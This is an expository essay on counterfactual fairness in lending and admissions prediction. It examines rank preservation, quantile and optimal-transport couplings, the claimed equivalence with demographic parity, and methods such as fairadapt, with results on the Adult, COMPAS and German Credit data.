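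This approach uses grades and test scores that Level 1 would discard, but it requires assumptions about what causes them. In the law-school model, knowledge has the same distribution in every group, so any average difference in grades between groups is due to the influence of race and sex. Someone who thinks that unequal schools also left students with unequal knowledge would have to draw a different graph. The estimates are also uncertain, because two test results give limited information about a student's knowledge.

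Level 3 assumes that each result is the sum of a group-dependent part and an individual error. The researchers predicted each student's college grades and test score from race and sex, subtracted the predictions, and used the remainders to predict first-year grades. A student who scored 3 points above the prediction for her group would also score 3 points above the prediction for any other group. This assumption determines the coupling, and as De Lara observes, any model with additive errors preserves ranks.

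The additive model, which makes the stronger assumption, was slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 0.918 compared with 0.929 for the knowledge-based model. Kusner and colleagues also used the knowledge-based model to simulate counterfactual students. The predictions of the model that used every feature changed with race but hardly with sex, because the estimated influence of sex on grades and test scores was small.

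Data can sometimes rule out an additive model. In the income example, such a model would change the woman's income from 45, which is 5 above the average for women, to 55, which is 5 above the average for men. But it implies that men's and women's incomes are equally spread out, and in the files men's are twice as spread out as women's. The lender can therefore reject the additive model, but he still cannot choose between the models that give 60 and 40, because both fit the data.

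Observed data still do not determine the counterfactual if we assume that the equation is invertible, so that income and sex together reveal U. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) assumes this, and also that U is independent of the protected attribute, so that each person has a single counterfactual value. Both income models satisfy these conditions, and each gives the woman with an income of 45 a single counterfactual income, but the two incomes differ.

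### The dispute over demographic parity

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal approval rates, which a lender can check by counting, without a causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two standards are nearly the same. If they are right, the lender doesn't need to worry about couplings.

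One half of their argument is sound under stated conditions. Counterfactual fairness gives each woman the same distribution of predictions as her male twin, so women as a group receive the same distribution as their twins. If ignorability holds, the twins have the same distribution of features as the actual men. Women and men therefore receive the same distribution of predictions, which is demographic parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for an unconfounded model of the Berkeley admissions, and Silva accepts it for the basic case.

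The implication can fail outside those conditions. Suppose a lender approves everyone over 40. Sex does not affect age, so the rule is counterfactually fair. But if older women rarely apply, 60 percent of the male applicants and 40 percent of the female applicants might be over 40, and the approval rates would differ. The implication also fails for path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness, which allow unequal admission rates like Berkeley's if department choice is a resolving variable.

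Where the conditions do hold, the lender can use parity as a test without specifying a coupling. If his approval rates differ between men and women, his predictor is not counterfactually fair under any coupling, but equal rates do not show that it is counterfactually fair.

In the other half of the argument, Rosenblatt and Witter turn any predictor that satisfies demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one, using what they call a trivial modification. They define the background term U as the original predictor's output, and then define a new predictor that returns U. Parity ensures that U is independent of the protected attribute, and changing someone's group does not change U, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

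Silva objects that the proof presents a mathematical construct as a fact about people. Calling a number U does not show that it would have stayed the same had the applicant been a man. He argues that an adversary can always pick a causal model that fits the data and under which a predictor that satisfies parity is unfair.

The income models illustrate his objection. Suppose the lender scores each applicant by how many standard deviations their income lies above their group's mean. The scores have the same distribution among men and women, so parity holds. The woman who earns 45 scores 1. In the first model her twin earns 60 and also scores 1, as counterfactual fairness requires. In the second her twin earns 40 and scores −1, so the predictor is unfair. If the lender flips the sign of every man's score, parity still holds, but the predictor becomes unfair in the first model and fair in the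 second.

Rosenblatt and Witter anticipate part of this. They cite a result by Nilforoshan and others that a predictor with demographic parity may fail counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the causal model, and they reply that they are free to build a model of their choice. Their claim can be defended if it means only that a suitable model exists. If ignorability holds, some model always fits the data and makes the predictor fair. This model pairs each woman with men who receive the same prediction, which is possible because parity makes each prediction equally common in both groups. But if the predictor makes any real use of income, other models that fit equally well make it unfair. Silva's adversary fails only against predictors such as a constant score or one based on age alone. The lender needs to know whether the predictor is fair under the true model, and he cannot infer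 that from the existence of a model that makes it fair.

With enough assumptions, parity implies counterfactual fairness. In an example from Silva, the protected attribute and the single feature are both normally distributed, and the predictor is linear. The feature is the attribute plus an individual error that stays the same in every counterfactual. Parity then forces the predictor to depend only on the error, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. If each counterfactual instead has its own error, parity no longer implies counterfactual fairness, although no experiment could distinguish the two cases.

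*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves a conditional version of the equivalence. In its causal model, a counterfactual redraws the random disturbances, so a student whose neighbour interrupted her homework might work in peace. Counterfactual fairness then means demographic parity among people who share the same value of a quantity computed from their features and group. The result is useful to anyone who accepts the model, but redrawing the disturbances is itself an assumption about the coupling.

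The unconditional claim is still repeated. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites the equivalence as established and attributes the weaknesses of demographic parity to counterfactual fairness.

Rosenblatt and Witter also tested the methods on the law-school data. The additive model failed two tests. The differences between actual and predicted test scores still varied between groups defined by race and sex, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the model's final predictions violated parity. The knowledge model passed both tests but had a typical error of 0.936, compared with 0.919 for a simple method that standardises scores within each group. Silva responds that an algorithm built on a wrong causal model is no evidence against the definition. He also objects that their version of Level 1 merely drops race and sex and keeps the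 features that these influence, which Kusner and colleagues had rejected as unfair. Both replies seem right, but the first makes the practical problem plainer, because the additive assumption could be tested and failed, while the assumptions about coupling cannot be tested.

Rosenblatt and Witter ranked 40 Black men by predicted grades and were puzzled to find that the knowledge model put them in a very different order from the methods designed for parity, although all of these methods met the same standards of fairness. Parity allows this because it constrains only how common each score is within a group, not who receives it. They propose also requiring a fair predictor to keep people within each group in the order that the unfair labels give them. This requirement excludes the predictor that reverses men's scores, but not the second income model, in which the best-paid women would be the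 worst-paid men. The lender can build a predictor that preserves order, but he has to assume that people would keep their order if the men's rule applied to them.

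## Rank preservation and how it identifies the counterfactual

If the lender assumes that people keep their rank, he can use his files to determine a single counterfactual income for the woman who earns 45. He finds her rank among women and looks up the income with the same rank among men. He must also assume ignorability, because he is treating the incomes of the men in the files as the incomes that women would have under the men's rule.

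### The quantile formula

Let F(x) be the share of women in the files who earn x or less, and let Q(r) be the income that a share r of the men do not exceed. Statisticians call Q(r) a quantile of the men's distribution. The formula is

counterfactual of x = Q(F(x)).

The derivation assumes that everyone has two incomes, one they would earn as a woman and one they would earn as a man.

1. In the files, 84 percent of women earn 45 or less. By ignorability, 84 percent of everybody would earn 45 or less as a woman.
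2. By rank preservation, the woman on 45 would hold the same rank if everybody earned by the men's rule. So 84 percent of everybody would earn no more as a man than she would.
3. By ignorability again, everybody's incomes as men have the distribution of the men's incomes in the files. Her income as a man is therefore the one that 84 percent of those men do not exceed, which is 60.

*Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version, in which the lender compares only people who share certain recorded characteristics, such as age.

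With two normal curves, people with the same rank are the same number of standard deviations from their group's mean, so the formula becomes 50 + 2 × (x − 40). Under the men's rule, a woman who earns 40 would earn 50, and one who earns 28 would earn 26. The second result looks odd if discrimination only hurts women, but some women would lose under any coupling, because a larger share of men than of women earn less than 28.

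Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Suppose that men of all incomes apply for loans, but only women who earn more than 40 do. The woman who earns 45 then outranks only 68 percent of the women in the files, so the formula gives 55. She would actually earn 60, because she would keep her rank in the whole population. If the files are representative but ranks would be reversed, the formula gives 60 when the correct value is 40.

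### Rank invariance in economics

Economists used the assumption earlier, under the name rank invariance. Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997), in *Making the Most Out of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments*, studied a randomised trial of job training in the United States. The trial gave them one distribution of earnings with training and another without it, but they wanted to know how the gains varied from person to person. They computed the gains assuming that everyone held the same rank in both distributions, then repeated the calculation with weaker and reversed correlations between the ranks.

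Chernozhukov and Hansen (2005), in *An IV Model of Quantile Treatment Effects*, estimated how a treatment that people choose for themselves shifts the distribution of outcomes. They used an instrument, a variable that affects the choice but not the outcome directly. For this purpose they could replace rank invariance with a weaker assumption, rank similarity. Under rank similarity, a person's rank may differ between the two conditions, but it must have the same distribution in both, given whatever led the person to choose one of them. Luck may move people up or down, as long as it does not systematically favour anyone under one condition.

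Rank similarity is too weak to answer the lender's question. If sex is unrelated to people's background terms, every value of ρ in the family of income models satisfies rank similarity, including −1, which reverses all ranks. The assumption is enough for questions about distributions, but the woman with an income of 45 could still have almost any income as a man.

### How different authors state the assumption

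Many authors state the assumption in terms of the structural equation. They assume that income is a strictly increasing or strictly decreasing function of the background term U, and that a person's U would be the same in the other group. Wu and colleagues call these two conditions strict monotonicity and homogeneity.

Plečko and Meinshausen rescale each background term so that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a variable increases with its background term, that term is the person's rank on the variable among people with the same direct causes. For salary, this is a woman's rank among women with her education. Their quantile preservation assumption is that these ranks stay the same when someone's sex changes. A person has a separate rank for each variable, so a woman may rank near the top in education and near the bottom in salary among women with her education.

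Wu and colleagues compare pairs of people instead of using the background term. They ask whether the person who is ahead in the actual world would also be ahead in the counterfactual one. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that switch, divided by the total number of pairs. Their rank preservation assumption is that this correlation equals 1 among people with the same covariates, which are the recorded characteristics the lender conditions on.

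They argue that rank preservation is no stronger than homogeneity plus strict monotonicity. If two women have the same covariates and each would have the same background term U as a man, the one with the higher U earns more in both worlds, so their ranks are preserved. Ranks can also be preserved without homogeneity. In their counterexample, a person's background term in one condition is the cube of the term in the other. Cubing changes most numbers but keeps them in the same order, so homogeneity fails while ranks stay the same.

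The first half of this proof works only if the outcome changes in the same direction as U increases in both groups, and strict monotonicity as Wu and colleagues define it does not require that. The income model that reverses ranks meets both conditions, yet under it the best-paid women would be the worst paid if they were men. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, give a similar example, with outcomes spread evenly from 0 to 1 in one group and from 1 to 2 in the other. A person at 0.8 moves to 1.8 if the outcome rises with U in both groups or falls with U in both, but to 1.2 if it rises in one group and falls in the other.

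Once the direction is fixed, the three versions differ little. In the counterexample with the cube, homogeneity holds if an analyst keeps one background term for both conditions and writes the cube into the equation for one of them. Wu and colleagues call their assumption only slightly weaker. Its advantage is that a lender can discuss it with people who know nothing about structural equations, by asking whether the better paid of two similar women would also be the better paid if both were men.

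In mediation analysis, "rank preservation" can mean something much stricter. *Representation Learning for Semiparametric Causal Mediation Analysis under No Essential Heterogeneity* (Faleh, Morelli and Brandt, 2026) describes a version in which each person deviates from the model's prediction by exactly the same amount under every condition. The woman who earns 45 is 5 above her group's average, so this version, like the additive model, would put her 5 above the men's average, at 55. Faleh and colleagues consider this implausible in many behavioural and biomedical settings. Their criticism applies only in part to the quantile formula, which lets her deviation grow from 5 to 10. But the formula still implies that two women with the same income and covariates would have the same income as each other if they were men, however different their talents.

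### Estimating the counterfactual from a sample

The obvious way to apply the formula is to estimate the woman's rank and then estimate the men's income at that rank. An earlier method by Xie and others does this with quantile regression, which predicts the income at a given rank from a person's characteristics. Wu and colleagues object that it fits one model to both groups and has to search for a separate rank for each person. They instead look for the income t that minimises

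average of |men's income − t| + (share of women earning more than x − share earning less) × t.

The first term alone is smallest at the men's median, 50. For the woman who earns 45, the bracket is 0.16 − 0.84 = −0.68, so the second term falls as t rises. The slope of the whole expression is twice the difference between the share of men who earn t or less and the share of women who earn 45 or less. The slope is zero where the two shares are equal, at t = 60. The expression is convex, so a computer minimizing it can't get stuck at another minimum.

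Few people in real files share all of the woman's characteristics, so the estimator gives more weight to those who closely resemble her. It also gives extra weight to people whose group is rare among people with the same characteristics. If the files contain almost no men of her age and occupation, her result will depend on those few men, and Wu and colleagues warn that the estimate may become unstable.

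One test of the estimator used 10,000 simulated people, for whom both outcomes were known. With 10 covariates, the estimator's typical error in a person's treatment effect on new data was 2.33, compared with 3.05 for quantile regression. With 40 covariates, the errors were 3.66 and 4.12. On a partly simulated dataset of 747 infants, the estimator's error was 1.50, better than quantile regression at 1.56 but worse than another method at 1.48.

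These results concern estimation and are not evidence that ranks persist in reality. In the main simulation, the researchers made one background term a multiple of the other, which preserves ranks among people with the same covariates. They also ran a test, with rank correlations of 0.3 and 0.5, in which they say the assumption fails. With 40 covariates and a correlation of 0.3, their method had an error of 10.84, compared with 13.25 for quantile regression. But they lowered the correlation by changing how the covariates affect the outcome. As they describe the simulation, people with the same covariates still keep their order, which is all the assumption requires.

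Their other dataset comes from a real job-training programme, where nobody knows the counterfactual outcomes. They measured how badly people would fare if each received training only when the method predicted a gain. Their method had a risk of 0.11, against 0.15 for the next best methods. That measure depends on average outcomes among people with and without training, so a method could do well on it and still be wrong about individuals.

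### The people with whom she is ranked

The woman who earns 45 can rank differently among all women than among women from families like hers. Suppose the lender also knows each applicant's family wealth, W, scored to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among both men and women. Everything else that affects income is E, which also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is independent of W. If women earn 40 + 3W + 4E and men earn 50 + 8W + 6E, the two groups have the same income curves as before, but family wealth raises men's incomes more than women's.

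If ranks persist among people with the same family wealth, E stays the same. Three women who all earn 45 then have different counterfactual incomes:

| Family wealth of a woman on 45 | Her E | Her income as a man |
|---|---|---|
| one standard deviation below average | 2 | 54 |
| average | 1.25 | 57.5 |
| one standard deviation above average | 0.5 | 61 |

Without family wealth, the formula gives all three 60. Here, rank preservation cannot hold both among all women and among women of equal family wealth. If it holds among women of equal family wealth, a woman from a poor family who now earns 46 would earn 55.5 as a man, which is less than a woman from a rich family who now earns 45 would.

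The lender has to condition on any shared cause of sex and income, because ignorability fails otherwise. Conditioning on other facts that sex does not influence may also help, because a wrong coupling does less damage within a narrow group. But narrow groups contain few people to rank, so the number of people in its files limits how narrow the lender can make the groups.

Education needs different treatment because sex influences it. A lender who ranked the woman's salary among women with her schooling, and then looked up that rank among men with the same schooling, would be treating education as a resolving variable. Plečko and Meinshausen adjust education first. If a woman has more schooling than 60 percent of women, they assign her the level that exceeds 60 percent of men's. They then find her salary rank among women with her actual schooling and look up that rank among men with the adjusted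 schooling. A full dataset requires this step for every variable that sex affects, in causal order.

### Ties

The formula requires a single rank for each person, but people with the same recorded value share a range of ranks. Plečko and Meinshausen give an example with a yes-or-no feature that 50 percent of the reference group (here, men) and 40 percent of the other group (women) have. Women without the feature occupy the lowest 60 percent of ranks among women, while men without it occupy the lowest 50 percent among men. Five sixths of these women would therefore still lack the feature as men and one sixth would have it, but nothing in the data identifies which women belong to which group.

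Giving each of these women an average value of 1/6 treats them alike, which may be acceptable when the lender predicts an amount. It helps little with a yes-or-no decision, because he would have to approve all of them or none. Plečko and Meinshausen choose one sixth of the women at random. The two groups then match, but an applicant's counterfactual record depends on chance and could change if the program were run again.

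More detailed records reduce the number of ties. If a bank stores only whether an income exceeds 40, all women above that line are tied, but hardly any are if it stores exact incomes. More detail helps only if the underlying quantity is continuous, however, and a criminal record or a degree may have no finer scale to record.

Wu and colleagues adapt their assumption to ties by using a version of Kendall's correlation that leaves tied pairs out of the denominator. In their example, four people have the outcomes 1, 2, 2 and 3 in one world and 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5 in the other, and the adjusted correlation is 1. But the same two people tie in both worlds. If 60 percent of women and 50 percent of men lack a feature, some of the women who lack it would have it as men, while others still would not. Women who were tied would then no longer be tied, so the adjusted correlation must be below 1. The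 extension therefore does not cover yes-or-no outcomes that occur at different rates in the two groups, which is the usual situation in disputes about fairness.

Rank preservation is also harder to apply to categories without a natural order, such as occupations. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest ordering them by the reference group's rate of good outcomes in each category, for example men's repayment rate in each occupation. This assumes the same order applies to women. If no order makes sense, they choose a coupling that changes as few people's categories as possible, but usually several couplings do this equally well.

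### Several variables at once

If one woman earns more and another has saved more, neither ranks higher overall. Handling the variables one at a time avoids this problem but requires a causal graph. In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) work without a graph and choose a coupling for all the variables together.

They use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a pile of sand into a new shape with the least effort. The women's distribution is the first pile and the men's is the second. Among all rules T that turn the women's distribution into the men's, they choose the one that minimises the average of

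‖x − T(x)‖²,

the squared distance between a woman's features x and her counterfactual features T(x).

For a single variable, this rule is the quantile formula. Suppose two women earn 40 and 45 and two men earn 50 and 60. Keeping the order costs 10² + 15² = 325, while reversing it costs 20² + 5² = 425. For several variables, a theorem by Brenier states that there is exactly one best rule if the women's features have a smooth enough distribution, and that it is the gradient of a convex function. The gradient of a convex function of one variable never decreases. With several variables, the corresponding property is that for any two women x₁ and x₂,

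(T(x₁) − T(x₂)) · (x₁ − x₂) ≥ 0.

On balance across the variables, the difference between two women's counterfactuals never runs opposite to the difference between the women themselves. The two may still switch order on one variable if the other makes up for it. When values are discrete, there may be no rule that gives each woman a single counterfactual, and the method then pairs a woman with several men, each with a probability.

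De Lara and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many couplings would satisfy their definition of a counterfactual model. One pairs each woman with a man picked at random, which reproduces the men's distribution but ignores everything about her. They prefer optimal transport because a computer can find it and it changes each person as little as possible while keeping the results realistic. They also prove that it matches the true counterfactuals under some causal models, including the common linear models with additive errors. A lender who does not know the causal model cannot tell whether it is one of these.

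Which pairing changes people's values "as little as possible" also depends on the units. Suppose the first woman earns 45 and has saved 2, and the second earns 40 and has saved 8, all in thousands. One man earns 60 and has saved 10, and another earns 50 and has saved 4. The pairing with the smallest total squared distance gives the first woman the income of 60, with a total of 405 compared with 433 for the other pairing. If the lender records savings in hundreds, the totals become 8,325 and 1,225, and she receives 50. Putting all variables on a common scale would make the choice less visible, but someone would still have to decide how much a difference in savings counts relative to a difference in income.

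De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues reintroduce the background term, modelling a person's background as a point drawn uniformly from a cube with one dimension for each variable. For each group, a flow carries these points to the observed outcomes along the path that takes the least energy, which is why they call the transport dynamic. To find a counterfactual, they run a person's outcome backwards through her own group's flow to recover her background, then run that background forwards through the other group's flow.

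They prove that if there is no confounding and the distributions meet certain smoothness conditions, the flow for each group is unique and invertible, so the observed data determine every counterfactual. This extends the quantile formula to outcomes as complex as images. The result still assumes that the true mechanism is the least-energy flow and that the background is uniform, and they acknowledge that the choice of background affects the counterfactuals. They also prove that the resulting map preserves order only when differences are weighted in a particular way. Preserving order in the ordinary sense requires further conditions. Going from women to men through the cube can therefore give a different answer from the direct route of De Lara and colleagues, though both routes give 60 when there is a single variable.

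De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on points on ellipses, where they knew the correct counterfactuals, and its average error was 0.76 percent. The same kind of flow without optimal transport had an error of 2.30 percent, and an earlier method had an error of 607 percent. They also altered real chest X-rays to estimate how they would look if the patient's recorded sex, race, age or disease were different. A classifier recognised race in the altered images almost as well as in real ones, but the researchers warn that such scores are not evidence of causal validity, and there is no real X-ray of the same patient as a member of another race to compare with the altered image.

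### Reasons to believe that ranks persist

Plečko and Meinshausen give five reasons for their assumption. It minimises the distance between the two worlds, and it keeps people in their original order. If the groups' distributions gradually became identical, each person's counterfactual value would approach their actual value. A woman would have had many of the same genetic, parental and social factors if she had been born male. Finally, a counterfactual world in which very successful people lost their high rank would be hard to call fair.

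The first reason supports rank preservation only as a convention, since labour markets need not change people as little as possible. The second restates the assumption. The argument about identical distributions is also weak, because it rules out a coupling that would still reshuffle people after the gap had closed, but not one that reshuffles them only while the gap is large.

The fourth reason is the only one about how incomes arise, and it gives rank preservation less support than it seems to. A woman may keep her talents and her parents in the other world, but they may affect her income differently there, as family wealth does in the example above. Parents and schools may also treat sons and daughters differently, so their influence might not have been the same. Rank preservation is most believable when both groups do similar work and employers reward the same qualities at different rates,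 and less believable when men and women hold different kinds of jobs.

The fifth reason is moral, and it may be the best one for a lender who wants a rule rather than a forecast. He can decide that a woman who outranks 84 percent of women deserves the same terms as a man who outranks 84 percent of men. That decision doesn't depend on whether she would have earned 60 without discrimination, so he cannot then tell her that she would have, or present the difference of 15 as the harm that discrimination did to her.

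If the lender means it as a forecast, he can sometimes refute it from his files. Suppose ranks persist among all women, whatever their family wealth, and sex is unrelated to wealth and to the background terms. Women at the 84th percentile must then come from families as wealthy, on average, as those of men at the 84th percentile. In the example above, the average wealth score at that percentile is 0.6 for women and 0.8 for men, so overall rank preservation is false. The lender can instead claim that ranks persist among people with the same family wealth, and test that claim with another fact that sex does not influence. Once he has conditioned on every such fact in his files, he can't use them to test the claim any further.

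No result of this kind could confirm the assumption. Passing the test means that the two groups look alike at each rank, which would also happen if people at the same rank looked alike in the data but would change ranks in the other world. Plečko and Meinshausen accept that their assumption is untestable even in principle, and they show what still holds if it is false. With no resolving variables, the adjusted features still have the same distribution in both groups, so any predictor that uses only those features satisfies demographic parity. The lender would approve the right number of women, but they might not be the women he would approve in the other world.

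## Rebuilding a dataset variable by variable

The formula for keeping ranks gives the lender one woman's income. To train a model for the unbiased world, he needs schooling, salary and repayment for every applicant. A woman's adjusted salary should suit her adjusted schooling, and her adjusted repayment should suit both. Two procedures build such a dataset by working through a causal graph one variable at a time. Plečko and Meinshausen wrote a program called fairadapt, and Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker devised a method that ranks people by how far they depart from a prediction. Both assume that the graph is correct and that people keep their ranks.

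### From causes to effects

fairadapt is a package for the programming language R. The user supplies the data, the graph and a list of resolving variables, which the program leaves alone. With men as the reference group, it works as follows:

1. It sets everyone's sex to male.
2. It sorts the variables that sex influences so that causes come before effects: education, then salary, then repayment.
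3. For the first of these variables, it estimates each woman's rank among women with the same direct causes.
4. It gives her the value that holds this rank among men whose direct causes match her adjusted ones.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for each remaining variable.

Suppose a woman has 12 years of schooling and earns 45 thousand, and the program has already raised her schooling to 14 years. Women with 12 years earn an average of 42 thousand, with a standard deviation of 3 thousand, so she is one standard deviation above their average. Men with 14 years earn an average of 55 thousand, with a standard deviation of 6 thousand. Her adjusted salary is one standard deviation above that average, or 61 thousand. If men with 12 years earn an average of 48 thousand with the same standard deviation, she would have been given 54 thousand had her schooling stayed at 12 years. The other 7 thousand comes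 from the extra schooling.

Few men in the files will match her exactly, so the program estimates ranks with a quantile regression forest, a large set of decision trees that each sort people into small groups by their characteristics. The people who are most often sorted into her group count most when the program estimates the range of salaries for someone like her.

fairadapt also adjusts the outcomes in the training data. Plečko and Meinshausen show why with an example in which one group, say men, scores half a point higher than women on a feature X, and the outcome is half of X plus noise. Sex also influences a resolving variable R, which has no effect on the outcome. If an analyst removes the sex difference from X but keeps the recorded outcomes, men's outcomes are still a quarter of a point higher than X can explain. Since R differs between men and women, a regression will use it as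 a stand-in for sex and predict higher outcomes for men again. Adjusting the outcomes as well removes the quarter point.

The lender can therefore train on adjusted features with adjusted outcomes, or on recorded features with recorded outcomes, but he should not mix the two. Either way, he must give the finished model adjusted features.

Plečko and Meinshausen also sketch a version for influences that are only partly fair. Suppose Black people have more convictions partly because the police watch them more closely, and an analyst wants to remove only this part of the difference. The analyst can tell the algorithm which direct causes of a variable to adjust. The algorithm then computes a person's convictions from the adjusted level of policing and the recorded race.

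### fairadapt on real records

Plečko and Meinshausen tried the program on the Adult dataset, which records whether each of 48,842 people earns more than $50,000 a year. Their graph has no link between sex and either age or race, but the women in the dataset are younger on average than the men and more often Black. They attributed this to sampling, kept only the white people, and dropped men at random until the ages matched. The data on the remaining 26,052 people fit the graph on these points, but the results cover only white people.

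They compared fairadapt with several other methods on accuracy and on the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. None of the others did better on both, though a method that reweights the training cases was marginally better on the COMPAS data, which record whether offenders in the United States reoffended within two years. Fairadapt does not change the outcomes in the test data, so accuracy here means agreement with the recorded outcomes.

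The COMPAS results also include some adjusted records, with white people as the reference group. One non-white man aged 30 had 17 prior offences and no juvenile record, and the program reduced his priors to 13. Another had 20 priors and two juvenile felonies, and it reduced these to 11 and none. The second man probably ended up with fewer priors than the first because the program ranks a man's priors among people with similar juvenile records, and 20 priors are less unusual for someone with two juvenile felonies. Its random treatment of tied counts may also have contributed. Keeping ranks within narrow groups can reverse the order of two people from different groups.

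### Ranking people by their residuals

Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker use a graph of German loan applications. Sex and age influence the amount a person requests and whether their savings are small, and all four variables influence whether the person is a good credit risk. Their rule changes a woman's amount and savings to the values at her rank among men of the same age, then adjusts her credit risk accordingly. On this graph, fairadapt would target the same values. The rule differs in its interpretation, because it leaves her sex unchanged, and in how it is estimated.

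Estimating a whole distribution of amounts for every age takes a lot of data. The researchers estimate only a typical amount for each age, and use the residuals, the differences between recorded and predicted amounts, to find ranks. Take a woman who asks for 3.5 thousand:

1. Fit one model to the women and another to the men, each predicting the amount from age. For her age, the women's model predicts 3.0 and the men's 4.0.
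2. Subtract the predictions from the recorded amounts. Her residual is 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5.
3. Rank her residual among the women's. If these are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, four of the five are no larger than hers, so her rank is 0.8.
4. Find the men's residual at that rank. If the men's residuals are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, it is 1.
5. Add it to the men's prediction. Her adjusted amount is 4.0 + 1 = 5.0.

Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020), in *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, carry over the residual itself instead of its rank. That would give her 4.5, without accounting for men's amounts varying twice as much as women's.

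Besides rank preservation, the five steps require the residuals within each sex to have the same distribution at every age, because the steps compare her with women of all ages. Suppose instead that the women's residuals of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 belong to women of her age and the other two to older women, and that the men's residuals of −2, 0 and 2 belong to men of her age. She then has the highest residual among women of her age, so the matching men's residual is 2 and her adjusted amount should be 6.0. The method would still give her 5.0.

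Yes-or-no variables raise a further problem. Suppose that 70 percent of women and 40 percent of men have small savings, which the bank codes as 1. The models predict the probability of a 1, so people with small savings have positive residuals and everyone else has negative ones. Women without small savings fill the lowest 30 percent of ranks among women, and men without small savings fill the lowest 60 percent among men. A woman ranked between 30 and 60 percent has small savings but receives a negative residual from the men, so her adjusted value usually rounds to 0.

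The women in this range have the smallest positive residuals, which means the model gave them the highest predicted probabilities of small savings. If small savings are most common among young women, the method will change young women's records first. fairadapt would choose at random among women of the same age. The residual method gives the same result on every run, but the argument for rank preservation does not show that these are the right women to change.

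When a new woman applies, the lender adjusts her amount and savings. For each, the lender computes her residual from the women's model, ranks it among those of the women in the training data, and adds the men's residual at that rank to the men's prediction. The lender does not adjust her credit risk, which is not yet known. A man's features go into the final model unchanged. The final model does not use sex, but the lender still has to ask for it to prepare the features.

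### A simulation with the correct graph

Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker compared the two methods in 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 10,000 applicants for training and 1,000 for testing. About 31 percent of the applicants were women. For each dataset they also simulated the unbiased world, in which women's amounts, savings and credit risk followed the men's distributions. They gave both methods the correct graph.

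On the unadjusted data, the average predicted chance of being a good risk was 0.1122 higher for men than for women. After adjustment, the results were:

| | Residual method | fairadapt |
|---|---|---|
| Average remaining gap | −0.0016 | 0.0008 |
| Middle 95 percent of runs | −0.0153 to 0.0120 | −0.0267 to 0.0292 |
| Rank correlation with the true unbiased world | 0.893 | 0.811 |
| Runs in which a test told savings apart from the true unbiased world | 0.4 percent | 27.6 percent |

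On average, fairadapt leaves a smaller gap than the researchers' own residual method, although they conclude that it reduces discrimination less. Fairadapt's results vary more from run to run, and the residual method is better at finding the individuals whom discrimination harmed most.

That advantage may come largely from the setup. The researchers generated the data with gamma and logistic models and used models of the same form in the residual method, while fairadapt had to learn the same relationships with forests on their default settings. A lender with real files does not know the true forms, so he cannot tell from the simulation which method would serve him better. The simulation also gives each woman in the unbiased world the men's value at her own rank, so it tests how well the methods estimate a rank-preserving world, but not whether ranks persist.

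The researchers also ran the methods in the other direction, moving men to women's level, and report that the direction had no relevant effect on performance. But the residual method did worse in this direction on five checks in their appendix, which compare women and men on accuracy, true and false positive rates, precision, and the share of positive predictions. A run passes a check if the two groups' figures differ by no more than about 5 percent. The residual method passed 4.7 checks on average when it moved women to men's level, but only 2.5 when it moved men to women's level. fairadapt passed 4.3 in both directions, and the true unbiased data passed 4.6 each time.

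Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker do not accept such checks as tests of fairness. Even if they are right, data that reproduced the unbiased world should pass about as many checks as the unbiased world does. Their advice to move the smaller group to the larger group's level therefore seems more important to their method than they suggest.

### The German Credit data

They then applied both methods to the German Credit data, which covers 1,000 loan applicants, using 800 for training and 200 for testing. They chose the graph for illustration and do not claim that evidence supports it.

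Both methods raised women's predictions on average and left men's average about the same. Savings changed much more than the amount. Under the residual method, the four women with the largest gains were aged 20 to 22. One of them, aged 22, had small savings and had asked for 1,567. The method raised the amount to 2,095 and recorded her savings as no longer small. Her predicted chance of being a good risk rose from 0.58 to 0.79. Under fairadapt, the woman with the largest gain was 24, and her predicted chance rose from 0.49 to 0.77.

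The researchers infer that discrimination affected young women most. This pattern may come partly from how the residual method selects whose savings to change, since all four women had their savings switched. The women who gained most under fairadapt, which does not select people this way, were 24, 26, 27 and 37. This gives the finding some independent support, though for a less sharply defined age group.

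Some men's predictions changed even though their features did not, because the new model was also trained on women's adjusted records. For example, the prediction for a 57-year-old man fell from 0.91 to 0.87.

The residual method's model was right about 75 percent of the women in the test set, the ordinary model about 71 percent, and the fairadapt model 69 percent. If women made up the same share of the test set as in the simulation, there were about 60 of them, so four percentage points are two or three people. The residual method's model was also predicting adjusted outcomes, while the ordinary model was predicting recorded ones. The researchers warn against using such figures to say that one model is better.

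### Sequential transport

Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2024), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, connect fairadapt with optimal transport. An older construction, the Knothe–Rosenblatt map, turns one distribution into another by moving one variable first, then a second variable given the first, and so on. They let the causal graph set the sequence, so that each variable depends only on its direct causes. The quantile formula Q(F(x)) then becomes

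Q(F(x | her direct causes) | her adjusted direct causes).

Fairadapt computes this for continuous variables. The method can handle a new applicant without solving the transport problem again, whereas transporting all variables at once generally requires a new solution. It also avoids the difficulty with units, because a rank is the same whether the bank records savings in hundreds or thousands.

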